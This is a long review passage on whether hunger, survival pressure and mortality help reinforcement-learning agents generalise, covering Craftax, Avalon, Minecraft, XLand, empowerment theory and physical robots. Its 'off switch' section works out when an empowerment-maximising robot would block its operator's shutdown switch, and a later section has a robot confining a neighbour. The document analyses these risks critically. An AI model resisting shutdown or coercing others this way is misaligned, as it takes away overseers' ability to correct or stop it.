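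A language model has since done much better. In *GlyphBench* (2026), OpenAI's Astra played Craftax from a text map, with a memory aid and its maximum reasoning effort. It earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in 2,304 steps. This was a single exploratory run, so its usual score could be quite different. The model's training text may well have included guides to similar games and perhaps Craftax's public code. Even so, the run suggests that broad training on human writing can prepare an agent for a survival game better than a billion steps of playing it.

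### Avalon's one reward for twenty tasks

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) came closest to replacing a task list with hunger. Its agent has a body with two hands in a three-dimensional world. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's energy, which it can gain only by eating. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's reward, this one has no target level above which eating more is penalized.

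The twenty tasks differ only in how the generator builds the world. For the climbing task, it places food where the agent has to climb to reach it, and for the bridge task, it puts a chasm in the way. The agent gets no separate reward for climbing or bridging. Sixteen tasks require one basic skill, and four combine several.

Albrecht and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 unseen worlds, 50 per task, and recorded 32 volunteers playing the same worlds in virtual reality for about 215 hours. On their scale, random play scores 0 and the average person scores 1. The best agent, after 500 million training steps, scored 0.23 overall. It scored 0.73 when food was nearby, 0.13 when it had to hunt and 0 when it had to throw. On the four combined tasks it averaged 0.04. An agent with a tenth of the training scored 0.20 overall, so more training would probably not have raised the best agent to the human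 average.

Some scores also overstate what the agents understood. For example, the agents learned to open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, instead of lifting it as a person would.

Albrecht and colleagues found that agents learned almost nothing from hunger alone. When the training worlds were drawn at random, agents rarely reached any food and ended up no better than random play. They learned only when the difficulty of the worlds rose after each success and fell after each failure. Using hunger as the reward meant the researchers didn't have to write one for each task, but they still had to design the worlds and control the order in which agents encountered them.

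Training on many tasks also helped agents partly learn to climb, descend and avoid predators, which they failed to learn when they trained on one of these tasks alone. Albrecht and colleagues also found that agents trained on just the sixteen basic tasks did as well on the four combined tasks as agents that had practised those four. This is weak evidence that the agents could combine skills, because scores on the combined tasks were close to zero.

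### Changing the reward in Minecraft

Minecraft offers the richest world of the five, but it is awkward for research. It is slow, gives researchers limited access to the full game state, and takes substantial engineering to modify, as *CrafterDojo* (2025) points out. It also has no agreed score, so results from different teams are hard to compare.

Many experiments score agents on their progress towards making a tool. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), for example, tasks agents with making an iron pickaxe from nothing. It awards up to 140 points for twelve kinds of event, from cutting a log (one point) to finishing the pickaxe (thirty). Eating and staying alive earn no points, so survival affects the score only if dying interrupts the work.

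One research team varied an agent's reward to see what the agent would learn about survival. They started with a network of about half a billion parameters that had been trained first to imitate videos of human play and then to make a diamond pickaxe. In the first experiment, they rewarded both exploration and survival. The agent earned two points for each new patch of ground and lost 300 for dying. Each step alive earned only 0.0002 points, so the agent would have had to survive 1.5 million steps to offset the penalty for one death.

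The team also started 70% of episodes at night. Agents die more often at night, and each reset had returned them to daylight, so they saw too little of the night to learn to survive it. They report that the agent learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and to behave differently after dark, but they did not evaluate it exhaustively.

The second experiment rewarded the agent in five stages for collecting the materials for an iron sword. The agent either repeated its earlier behavior or wandered at random. The team suspected that imitation had given the network a goal that overrode the new reward. A simpler explanation is that the agent had too little training, since each stage lasted only 10,000 game ticks, or about eight minutes of play, in ten parallel copies of the game.

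In the third experiment, the agent earned points only for collecting items. An agent that lives longer can collect more, so the team expected it to learn survival as an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps achieve another. It became good at gathering but never learned to eat or build shelter, and it kept dying of hunger or at night. An instrumental reason to survive is evidently not enough if the agent has no practical way to discover how. The result is weak evidence about more capable agents, which may already know that they need to eat.

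### What hunger itself contributes

Some agents have no outside reward and only seek new experiences. In many games such an agent can survive by doing nothing, so it may settle into pointless behaviour without any penalty. Hafner gave Crafter constant pressure from hunger and monsters to prevent this. Hafner's two novelty-seeking agents drank in about half of their episodes, compared with 9% for random play. This doesn't show that thirst changed what they learned, because an agent that explores will come across more lakes anyway.

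*Thinking with Patterns* (2026) removed hunger, thirst, fatigue, night, all creatures and eight of the 22 achievements from Crafter to make the game predictable enough to plan a whole sequence of moves in advance. The change was not meant to test what the needs contribute. It shows that needs and danger make planning harder, but not that they make an agent more general.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues changed ForageWorld so that agents could no longer hurt predators, but kept the predators and hunger. The agents moved in much the same way and lived about as long, so they had probably been relying on avoiding predators all along.

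Choe and colleagues compared games with and without foraging. The same trained network spread teammates out when they needed to find food and water, and kept them in tight groups for fighting when they didn't. Hunger clearly changed their behaviour, but the two games also differed in maps, enemies and rules for winning. Because training included both games, the comparison also can't show what the network would have learned without hunger.

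A direct test could compare ten Craftax agents trained with hunger and ten trained without it. Training all twenty for a billion steps each would take about 21 hours in total on one graphics card and cost around $60 at the price assumed above. Making the comparison fair would be harder, because agents that never need to eat have more time to practise everything else. Researchers would have to score both groups on the same achievements, none of which could depend on eating or drinking. They would then have to test both groups in unfamiliar worlds with and without hunger, since the group trained with hunger would have an advantage if every test world required finding food.

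## Open-ended play without a survival drive: XLand

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to produce general agents through variety alone in XLand, a simulated playground where no one eats and every episode lasts two minutes, whatever the agent does. The nearest thing to death is being tagged by another player, which makes the agent disappear for three seconds and then return to where it started. The agent loses time this way, so it has an instrumental reason to avoid being tagged.

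XLand contains scarcity, since two players may compete for the same purple sphere, but a player that fails to get it loses only points.

### How XLand makes its tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds each task from a world, a game and a set of other players. A program lays out the world from tiles, including ramps and raised floors, and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrains.

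The game gives each player a goal built from a set of about 200 simple statements, such as "I am holding a yellow sphere" or "the opponent cannot see me". Statements joined with "and" form an option, and options joined with "or" form a goal. A player might have to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or else see an opponent while standing near the yellow sphere. The agent earns one point for every step on which its goal is true, up to 900 in an episode. With three options of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

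The other players can change what the agent should do even when the world and the game stay the same. Suppose the agent has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If a rival takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the rival tags the agent on sight, the agent should hide or tag the rival first.

Most random tasks would teach an agent little, because it would either never score or score easily. The system therefore tests each candidate task by having the agent and a control program that acts at random play it ten times each. The agent trains on the task only if it rarely gets a high score but usually beats the control, and the control does badly. The thresholds for these tests also change during training. Agents train in populations, and when one clearly outperforms another, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters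 the copy's thresholds.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way. Each generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of other players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. The ordinary reward discourages an agent from exploring once it has reached its goal, because it may lose points by touching anything.

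The choice of training tasks strongly affected performance. After 16 billion steps, still early in training, agents with both task selection and the modified reward scored in 84% of test tasks, while agents with neither learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, removing task selection reduced scores near the bottom of the agents' range by about 65%.

### Results and cost

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. Each agent played an average of 65 episodes per task, for a total of about 850 years of play at normal speed. Each used eight of Google's TPUv3 chips and processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 200 billion steps would take 46 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training each agent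 would cost about $18,000, excluding the rest of its population and the earlier generations.

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 generated tasks held out from training and on 42 hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent scored in 95% of the generated tasks, though scoring required only one rewarded step out of 900. People could not have scored in the remaining tasks either, mostly because those tasks required an unwilling opponent to hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level set by other trained agents, not by people. On the hand-designed tasks, it averaged 585 points out of 900.

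Some of the agent's behaviour looked inventive. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. In another, it shuffled three cubes for about fifty seconds until they were in the right order, then stopped. The agent never observes its reward, so it had to recognise the solution by sight. DeepMind cautions that such behaviours often appear accidental, although they occur consistently.

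### The chasm

One failure is directly relevant to the case for survival training. The agents had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm, but they fell in and could not get out. None of their training worlds contained a place they couldn't escape, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents therefore acted as if they could not get trapped.

The agents' falls into chasms fit the claim by Christov-Moore and colleagues that an agent needs to face irreversible loss to generalise well. But the agents had no experience of traps, and a hungry agent trained in worlds without chasms would probably have fallen in too. If the generator had included chasms, ordinary reward might have been enough to teach caution, because a trapped agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

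The agents also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row. In another task, a second player followed the agent around, and the agent had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never discovered that it could do this because it never experimented with the other player's behaviour. It learned to do so after 100 million more training steps on that task, which took about half an hour. Across a selection of the hand-designed tasks, similar extra training raised the agent's score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. New agents given the same half hour of training, without the earlier broad training, reached only 9%.

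### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli et al., 2023) describes an agent trained to learn new tasks without further changes to its network. Each of its XLand tasks has its own rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

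During training, the Adaptive Agent got between one and six tries at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after every try, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use the first try to learn the rules and score more on later ones. This is *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by reinforcement how to learn from experience. Some mistakes could not be undone within a try, because the wrong pair of objects could disappear and put the goal out of reach. These losses lasted only a few seconds, and the agent faced nothing like death.

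The single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. An automatic selector kept an archive of the tasks where it estimated the agent was falling furthest short of what it could achieve. Agents trained with this selector did much better than agents given tasks at random.

The Adaptive Agent improved with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't, including one that required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. The agent stopped improving after 13 tries, but training with up to 24 tries and a longer memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour.

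Bauer and colleagues also tested the effect of task variety. They trained networks of two sizes and, for each size, compared training on 200 million distinct tasks with training on 25 billion. The larger pool led to better scores on unseen tasks, and it helped the larger network more. The survival games lack a similar controlled comparison for hunger. However, the unseen tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result does not show how well the agent would do outside XLand.

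### Generated worlds in 2025 and 2026

XLand's designers had to program its physics and rules. A *learned world simulator*, a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, can learn much of both from recordings. DreamerV2's model of Crafter is a small example. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has since let its game-playing agent SIMA 2 practise in such worlds. They could provide far more visual variety than XLand, but they are less suited to survival training. Hunger may take longer than a few minutes to matter, and a simulator cannot make food scarce if it doesn't keep track of which food an agent has eaten.

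The AI company Prime Intellect, which publishes open training environments, also generates tasks, but for language-model agents. Its *General Agent* (2026) uses one language model to write tasks and another to attempt them. The writer creates a small database, tools for changing it, a request from an imaginary customer, a solution and a program that checks the result. The solver then makes 20 attempts. The easiest version of a task must have a success rate of at least 80%. The writer then adds complications to produce four harder versions, with target success rates that fall in steps to between 0 and 20%. Like XLand's selector, this method uses an agent's results to judge difficulty.

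More than 1,000 copies of the writer worked in parallel for several days and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains. In one task, a pregnant customer with $210 to spend wants a massage with soft pressure. The model GLM-5.1 usually books the "Prenatal Massage", although the database lists its pressure as medium. The customer's budget is a scarce resource, but an agent that overspends only fails the task and loses none of its own running time.

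During reinforcement learning, the average reward of a model with 30 billion parameters rose from 30% to about 70% on these tasks. Prime Intellect measured transfer in a separate experiment, which trained another model to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's recorded attempts. That model's score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on a test of calling software functions, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on a harder test with real tools. These gains came from copying a stronger model, so they show that the recordings were useful but not that practice on generated tasks makes an agent more general.

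The collection is also fixed for now, because the writer produced it before training began. GLM-5.1 already solves 79% of the hardest tasks on average, so it has little left to learn from them. Prime Intellect plans to generate harder tasks against stronger solvers, and eventually to do so during training.

### What makes an environment open-ended?

Researchers disagree about what would let learning continue indefinitely. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, criticise two definitions from 2024 that call an environment open-ended if what an agent produces there remains novel and learnable to an observer. It is novel if the observer stays uncertain about what will come next, and learnable if past observations help to predict it. Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could meet both conditions forever without getting better at anything.

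They propose to measure how much an agent needs to know in order to do well. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with at least that expected reward. In symbols,

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ

where ρ is the reward level, θ is what the agent doesn't know about the environment, A is its action, and I is the mutual information between them. Suppose that one of eight boxes contains food. Choosing at random finds it an eighth of the time and requires no information. Finding it every time requires three bits, and a fourth bit would be useless. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent's bit-equivalent, averaged over all its steps so far, keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

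Their example is an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, and for about five in six of them that amount is negative. An agent can turn on any finite number at once, so it can always do better by finding another good switch and leaving it on. A version with a capped reward also qualifies. Endless choice alone is not enough, because if the agent can pull only one of infinitely many unrelated levers at a time, its average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

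The definition covers only *bandits*, environments where an action does not affect later situations, so it does not yet account for bodies, stores of food or death. Its logic still suggests that scarcity mostly adds difficulty. On Yoshida's grid, the forager mainly needs to learn which of two objects is food, which is one bit of information. Halving the size of the meals would make survival harder, but the forager would still need the same bit. Scarcity could add more to learn if familiar foods ran out and the agent had to work out how to find or eat each new one. Even then, the supply of unfamiliar foods would make the environment open-ended, while hunger would give the agent a reason to learn about them. Death works against open-endedness in this sense, because a dead agent learns nothing more.

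No agent of fixed size can strictly meet this standard either. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment with a finite number of possible actions is never open-ended. If choosing a network counts as the action, the limit for the Adaptive Agent is about 11 billion bits, at 32 bits per parameter. For real agents, it is more useful to ask how long an environment keeps rewarding new knowledge before they reach such a limit.

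### How much variety explains

XLand shows that agents can learn to handle many unfamiliar games without a survival drive. The Adaptive Agent's results also show that more varied training helps. Both findings come from worlds with the same few shapes and the same physics, so they support only a limited kind of generality.

The XLand results don't show whether survival pressure adds anything, because none of the agents had an energy store. Comparing these agents with Avalon's hungry ones wouldn't help, since XLand's final agents trained for 400 times as many steps as Avalon's best agent, in a different world and with a different scoring system. In both projects, agents learned far more when task difficulty followed their progress, so a good order of tasks may matter more than whether the agent gets hungry.

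This also makes a fair experiment harder to design. If researchers gave half of XLand's agents an energy store, those agents would fail different tasks, and the selector would choose different training tasks for them. Any difference in the results could come from the tasks rather than the energy store. Researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks in the same order, and run the experiment once with an order that suits each group. The tests should also include chasms, to show whether an energy store makes agents more careful around traps.

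## The proposal to build mortal, vulnerable agents

XLand's agents became fairly general without having to keep themselves alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such agents still lack something important, and propose building agents that wear out, run down unless they act, and can die permanently. They expect these agents to cope better with a changing world, and perhaps to protect others as well as themselves. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so readers have to judge it mainly on its reasoning.

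### From feeling machines to mortal agents

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the paper, had already made a related proposal with Kingson Man. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the common idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A living thing has a goal of its own that underlies all the others, to keep its body in a condition that lets it stay alive. Man and Damasio want machines to have this goal too. They look for suitable bodies in soft robotics, where engineers have made electronic skin that locates damage and materials that heal themselves.

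They argue that in organisms with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help steer behaviour. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think today's robots lack feelings because nobody designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. A machine that senses threats to its own existence might develop something equivalent to feelings.

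Christov-Moore and colleagues keep the vulnerable body and add irreversible death. They use Martin Heidegger's term "being-in-the-world" for an agent that is part of its environment, and his term "being-towards-death" for the agent's drift towards failure.

### Death without a reset

In their account, an agent consists of sensors, a policy that chooses what to do, and actuators that carry it out. *Sensitivity* means that the surroundings can directly change any of these parts. *Vulnerability* is the extent to which such changes make a terminal state more likely. Sensitivity has benefits too. A young child is easily changed by its surroundings, which makes it easy to harm but also quick to learn.

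*Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states with its current sensors, policy and actuators. An agent can lose its integrity before it dies. For example, if Yoshida's forager has three points of charge left and the only food is four moves away, it can still move, but it will die before it reaches the food.

In this account, an agent is *mortal* if it can die and cannot be reset. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the energy or the number of steps needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a jar is easy to undo, smashing the jar is hard to undo, and death cannot be undone with any amount of effort.

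A learning algorithm treats this kind of death the same way as the end of an ordinary episode, because no more rewards arrive after either. But a mortal agent doesn't get another episode in which to use what it learned from dying. It has to learn about death from near misses, from watching others die, or from knowledge built in by its designers or inherited from its ancestors.

A designer therefore cannot make an agent mortal just by changing its reward. Someone also has to delete the network and every backup. Schmidgall and Hays's agents came close, since each one died permanently, but it was the population that adapted, through mutated copies.

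### Why mortality might make an agent general

The argument starts from drift, meaning that the agent's body wears out and its energy runs down, so doing nothing will eventually kill it. Some errors are also fatal, so the agent needs to predict the effects of its actions. For example, a robot might learn to find its charger by driving towards a lamp that hangs over it. This habit fails if someone moves the lamp, but a robot that knows the charger provides the energy can look for the charger itself.

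Since the agent is part of its world, a good model of the world also has to include the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the agent could use forecasts of its own integrity to judge whether things are going well or badly. If the forecast worsens and the agent can't fix the problem, they call the result stress, a signal that its model or policy needs revising. In animals, severe stress often makes deeper changes in behaviour possible. This signal would be available in every environment, so a designer would not have to write a new reward for each one.

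The need to survive could also keep an agent's curiosity useful. An agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict may watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. An agent whose resources are running out has to look for information that helps it survive.

However, an agent must experiment to learn what causes what, and the threat of death discourages experimenting. Craftax agents stayed out of the dungeons for this reason. The argument seems most convincing for worlds in which an agent can make many small mistakes before it risks a fatal one.

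The evidence is still limited. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite work by Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven on homeostatic neural networks that adapt to concept shift, in which the correct labels for familiar inputs change, but relearning labels is much easier than surviving in an unfamiliar world.

### Measuring an agent's options

An agent can't foresee everything it will need, so Christov-Moore and colleagues expect it to keep its options open. They measure those options by *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Daniel Polani is also an author of the newer proposal. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it, empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will later register. In symbols,

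E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A

where s is the current state, A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum means that empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats it as a property of a body and its surroundings, which a poor controller may not fully use.

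When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. With eight rooms it has 3 bits, but if it can't tell two of the rooms apart, they count as one. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. Two buttons that each light a different lamp give 1 bit, but if one press in ten lights the wrong lamp, they give 0.53 bits.

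A dead agent stays in the same state whatever happens, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. More empowerment should therefore mean, on average, a lower risk of death.

Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead it is calculated. The doomed forager can still reach six squares within two steps, counting the one it is on, which gives it 2.6 bits. Over five steps it has 0 bits, because every sequence of moves ends in death. Christov-Moore and colleagues give the example of sleep, which reduces an animal's empowerment for a while but protects it in the long run.

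Empowerment is a less obvious route to general ability. Salge and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to make an agent explore, since an agent that already has many options can have little reason to learn about the rest of its world. Empowerment also gives an agent no reason to pursue a goal that would leave it with few options, such as making a repair at the end of a narrow pipe. Christov-Moore and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts how accurately the agent can predict what it will observe as a result of its actions. This may give the agent more reason to learn.

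### The off switch

A switched-off agent also has 0 bits of empowerment, because it can't act. Salge and colleagues describe an aversion to death as a natural result of maximising empowerment, and the same reasoning applies to shutdown.

Suppose the robot with four rooms estimates a probability *p* that its operator will switch it off at the next step. If it does nothing, its expected empowerment is 2 × (1 − *p*) bits. It can also park in front of the switch so that nobody can press it, which leaves it with three rooms, or 1.58 bits. A robot that maximizes only empowerment will block the switch whenever *p* is above about 21%.

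An agent that looks far enough ahead may accept a temporary shutdown. If the operator always restarts a robot after an hour, the shutdown takes away few of the robot's options when it measures them a day ahead, but all of them when it measures only ten minutes ahead.

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) suggest that a robot should protect its human partner's empowerment as well as its own. They consider a kill switch a crude safeguard, because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital task can cause harm. Their approach would give the robot some reason to leave the switch alone, since a person who can turn it off has one more option. But if that option takes the person from four possible outcomes to five, it adds only 0.32 bits to their empowerment. A robot that gives both kinds of empowerment equal weight would still block the switch if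 *p* were above about 37%. The designer could give the person's empowerment more weight, but then that weight would make the robot safe, rather than its vulnerability.

The agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose would use empowerment to protect their integrity rather than maximise empowerment for its own sake. This doesn't solve the problem, because their basic drive is to avoid terminal states, and permanent shutdown is one.

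### From self-maintenance to care

An agent that shares its world with others has to predict what they will do. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that it could do this by reusing its model of its own body. If it knows how a low battery affects its own body, it can work out how a low battery affects its neighbour. But understanding a neighbour's weakness doesn't lead an agent to help, and the agent could use the same knowledge to attack the neighbour.

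In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether seeing another agent's need is enough to make an agent share food. One agent, the possessor, had food that it could eat or pass to a partner that had none. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and the episode ended if either agent went ten steps without recovering. The possessor rarely shared when it was rewarded only for meeting its own needs, and letting it see the partner's energy level made no real difference.

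The possessor shared regularly only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. With this change, if low energy counts as one unit of drive, the possessor earns one unit of reward for eating when hungry and half a unit for feeding a hungry partner. Possessors that couldn't see the partner's energy gave the partner food very often as a precaution, while those that could see it shared mainly when the partner needed food.

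Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a two-dimensional field where both agents could move. An agent that became too weak or injured to move depended on the other to bring it food, but the agents still did not help each other unless their drives were linked.

These results seem to be evidence against the idea that dependence leads to care, since the possessor's own episode ended if the partner starved. However, a drive-reduction reward gives a well-fed agent little reason to prolong an episode, so the possessor had needs but probably no incentive to stay alive. An agent rewarded for every step it lived might have learned to feed the partner to keep itself alive, but Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent.

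Such an agent would help only while helping served its own interests. Suppose the robot has a neighbour, and opening a heavy door to four more rooms takes two robots. With a working neighbour, the robot can reach eight rooms instead of four, so keeping the neighbour charged is worth 1 bit. If someone wedges the door open, the neighbour becomes worthless to the robot. If the neighbour instead keeps blocking two of the original four rooms, the robot gains 1 bit by locking it in a cupboard. Even when the robot needs help with the door, it does best with a neighbour that opens the door on command, so it has a reason to keep the neighbour running but not to leave it free.

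Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can be zero-sum, and that an agent can gain it by forcing others to serve. They reply that agents can often gain more by pooling resources and sharing information, and that their behaviour will depend heavily on the environment and on the bodies of the agents around them. This reply is reasonable, but it means that vulnerability alone does not produce care. Designers would have to find and maintain conditions in which agents benefit from helping each other.

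They also suggest that mortality could lead an agent to care about others, because it could extend its striving beyond its own life by empowering those who will outlive it. But by their own definition, a dead agent has no empowerment, however well the survivors do. To benefit from the survivors' future, the agent must already treat that future as its own, which is what they set out to explain. Evolution can explain this in animals, because parents that protect their young leave more descendants with the same tendency. Artificial agents might need a similar selection process.

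### Experiments so far

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose simulations in which, for example, an energy shortage could limit an agent's computing and a toxin could make its world model hallucinate. Researchers would measure how well agents maintain their integrity, then add other agents with different bodies and see when the agents cooperate.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) have since carried out part of this programme in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and joined their tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled one motor and tried to maximise its influence over its own pendulum's angle 1.3 seconds later. This influence is greatest near the upright position, where a small push can decide which way the pendulum falls.

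When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the other pendulum back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. An agent that could choose its own strength would therefore have a reason to become dominant.

Shah and colleagues then made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other pendulum could then stand up even when its motor was too weak to lift it alone. The researchers had written the concern for others into the objective, as Yoshida and Man had with their agents.

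Helping one agent can also leave others with fewer options. In a simulated flock of 100, Shah and colleagues made 99 agents maximise the empowerment of a single leader. The helpers lined up with each other and gave up much of their freedom of direction, while the leader moved the opposite way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that a simulated assistant can similarly reduce a bystander's options by helping its user.

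None of this tests the central claim about mortality. The pendulums and flock could not die, and their agents calculated each move from known physics rather than learning how to act. Yoshida and Man's agents did learn, but after each failure the environment reset and they tried again.

### Could such agents suffer?

If things can go badly for a machine, it may be able to suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale. His objection applies directly to Man and Damasio's proposal to build machines with equivalents to feeling. It also applies to the stress signal proposed by Christov-Moore and colleagues, which indicates that an agent faces harm it can't immediately avoid. They do not discuss whether their agents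 could suffer. If simulated agents live for a few hundred steps each, a training run of a billion steps includes millions of deaths.

Someone could object that maintaining homeostasis doesn't require feeling anything. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner already restores its own homeostasis when it returns to its charger. Few people would say that it suffers while doing so.

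This reply is less convincing for the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) explains that Damasio's theory ties consciousness to the ability to identify oneself in the world and relate oneself to it, and that a computer program could in theory implement Damasio's whole model. A basic vacuum cleaner has little or no model of itself, but the proposed agents are supposed to develop a detailed one, so anyone who accepts Damasio's theory has more reason to worry about them.

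Engineers might still get the useful behaviour from agents that don't feel. The agent with food in Yoshida and Man's experiment shared it because of one extra term in its reward, and nothing about the experiment suggests that the agent felt distress. If simple terms like this are enough, engineers may not need to build agents with a rich sense of self. But if agents become caring only when they can feel, the experiments that show the proposal is right will also be the most likely to cause suffering.

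## Physical robots that can run down or break

Physical robots face real scarcity and damage, but they allow far fewer of the attempts that reinforcement learning relies on. Restarting a simulated agent after it dies takes a fraction of a second, whereas a robot that falls down the stairs may break a limb and be out of use for a week while its trainers wait for parts. Even a robot that never falls wears out its motors and battery by practising.

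A physical robot is vulnerable, but it usually isn't mortal in the sense Christov-Moore and colleagues intend. If it breaks beyond repair, engineers can load its saved network into another body.

### A billion steps on one robot

A billion steps of Craftax take about an hour and cost roughly $3. A robot that chooses ten actions per second would need 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years without a break, to take as many steps. If each charge lasts two hours and recharging takes another two, the run would take 6.3 years and almost 14,000 charges. The robot would go through about 28 batteries if each fades after 500 charges.

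A hundred robots could share the work and finish in 23 days. Assuming $2,000 per robot and one attendant at $30 an hour for every ten robots, this would cost about $370,000 before repairs. If each robot broke down once in every 100 hours of running, the team would need nearly 280 repairs.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months to collect more than 800,000 attempts at picking up objects. The grippers' fingers wore down unevenly, so arms of the same model gradually stopped being identical.

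A single skill can take much less practice. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot a learned world model of the kind DreamerV2 used in Crafter. Starting on its back, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk within an hour. After ten more minutes of practice, it could withstand pushes or quickly get back up. The robot learned this one useful behaviour quickly because the researchers had written a reward for each stage, and it was still far from having general ability.

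### What simulators leave out

Most teams avoid the cost of hardware by training in simulation and copying the trained network to the robot. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. The simulated robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, and the trained network also worked on a real robot.

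No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the friction, weight or motor strength in simulation from one episode to the next, a method called *domain randomisation*. A network that can walk in all of these simulated bodies has a good chance of walking in the real one. But the method covers only the differences that engineers think to include. If training varies motor strength between 80% and 120% of normal, the network has never practised with a worn motor that delivers 70%.

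Wear is hard to simulate because it is slow. A simulator for walking robots calculates forces every few thousandths of a second, while a gear wears down over months. Engineers can take a shortcut, such as removing 1% of a motor's strength for every 100 hours of use, but real wear also depends on load, heat, dust and how the robot has moved. Batteries are similarly hard to simulate because they age faster when hot, and an old battery's voltage sags when several motors draw power at once, so a robot may stand without trouble at 15% charge and then collapse when it tries to climb a step.

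Breakage is hard to simulate because most robot simulators treat the body as rigid parts connected by joints, and a bent or cracked part no longer fits that description. Engineers could damage real parts and measure how they behave, but they would need to damage many of them.

These gaps matter more for survival training than for most other kinds, because the agent learns to survive damage as the simulator models it. If simulated gears never wear out, the agent has no reason to use them gently. If the simulated battery loses exactly one point per step, the agent can learn to reach its charger with one point left, and a real robot that did the same would soon be stranded.

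### Charging, healing and rebuilding

Recharging is the oldest form of self-maintenance in robots. Grey Walter's machines could recharge themselves around 1950, and robot vacuum cleaners do it routinely. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, Walker S2, that swaps its own battery in about three minutes. All of these machines depend on people to provide electricity and a working charger.

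Robots that find their own energy have had much less power. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) built *EcoBot-III*, a robot that ran on 48 microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria release electricity as they break down food. It took in food and water, digested the food, got rid of the waste and kept going for seven days, but it had so little power that it had to save up energy between movements.

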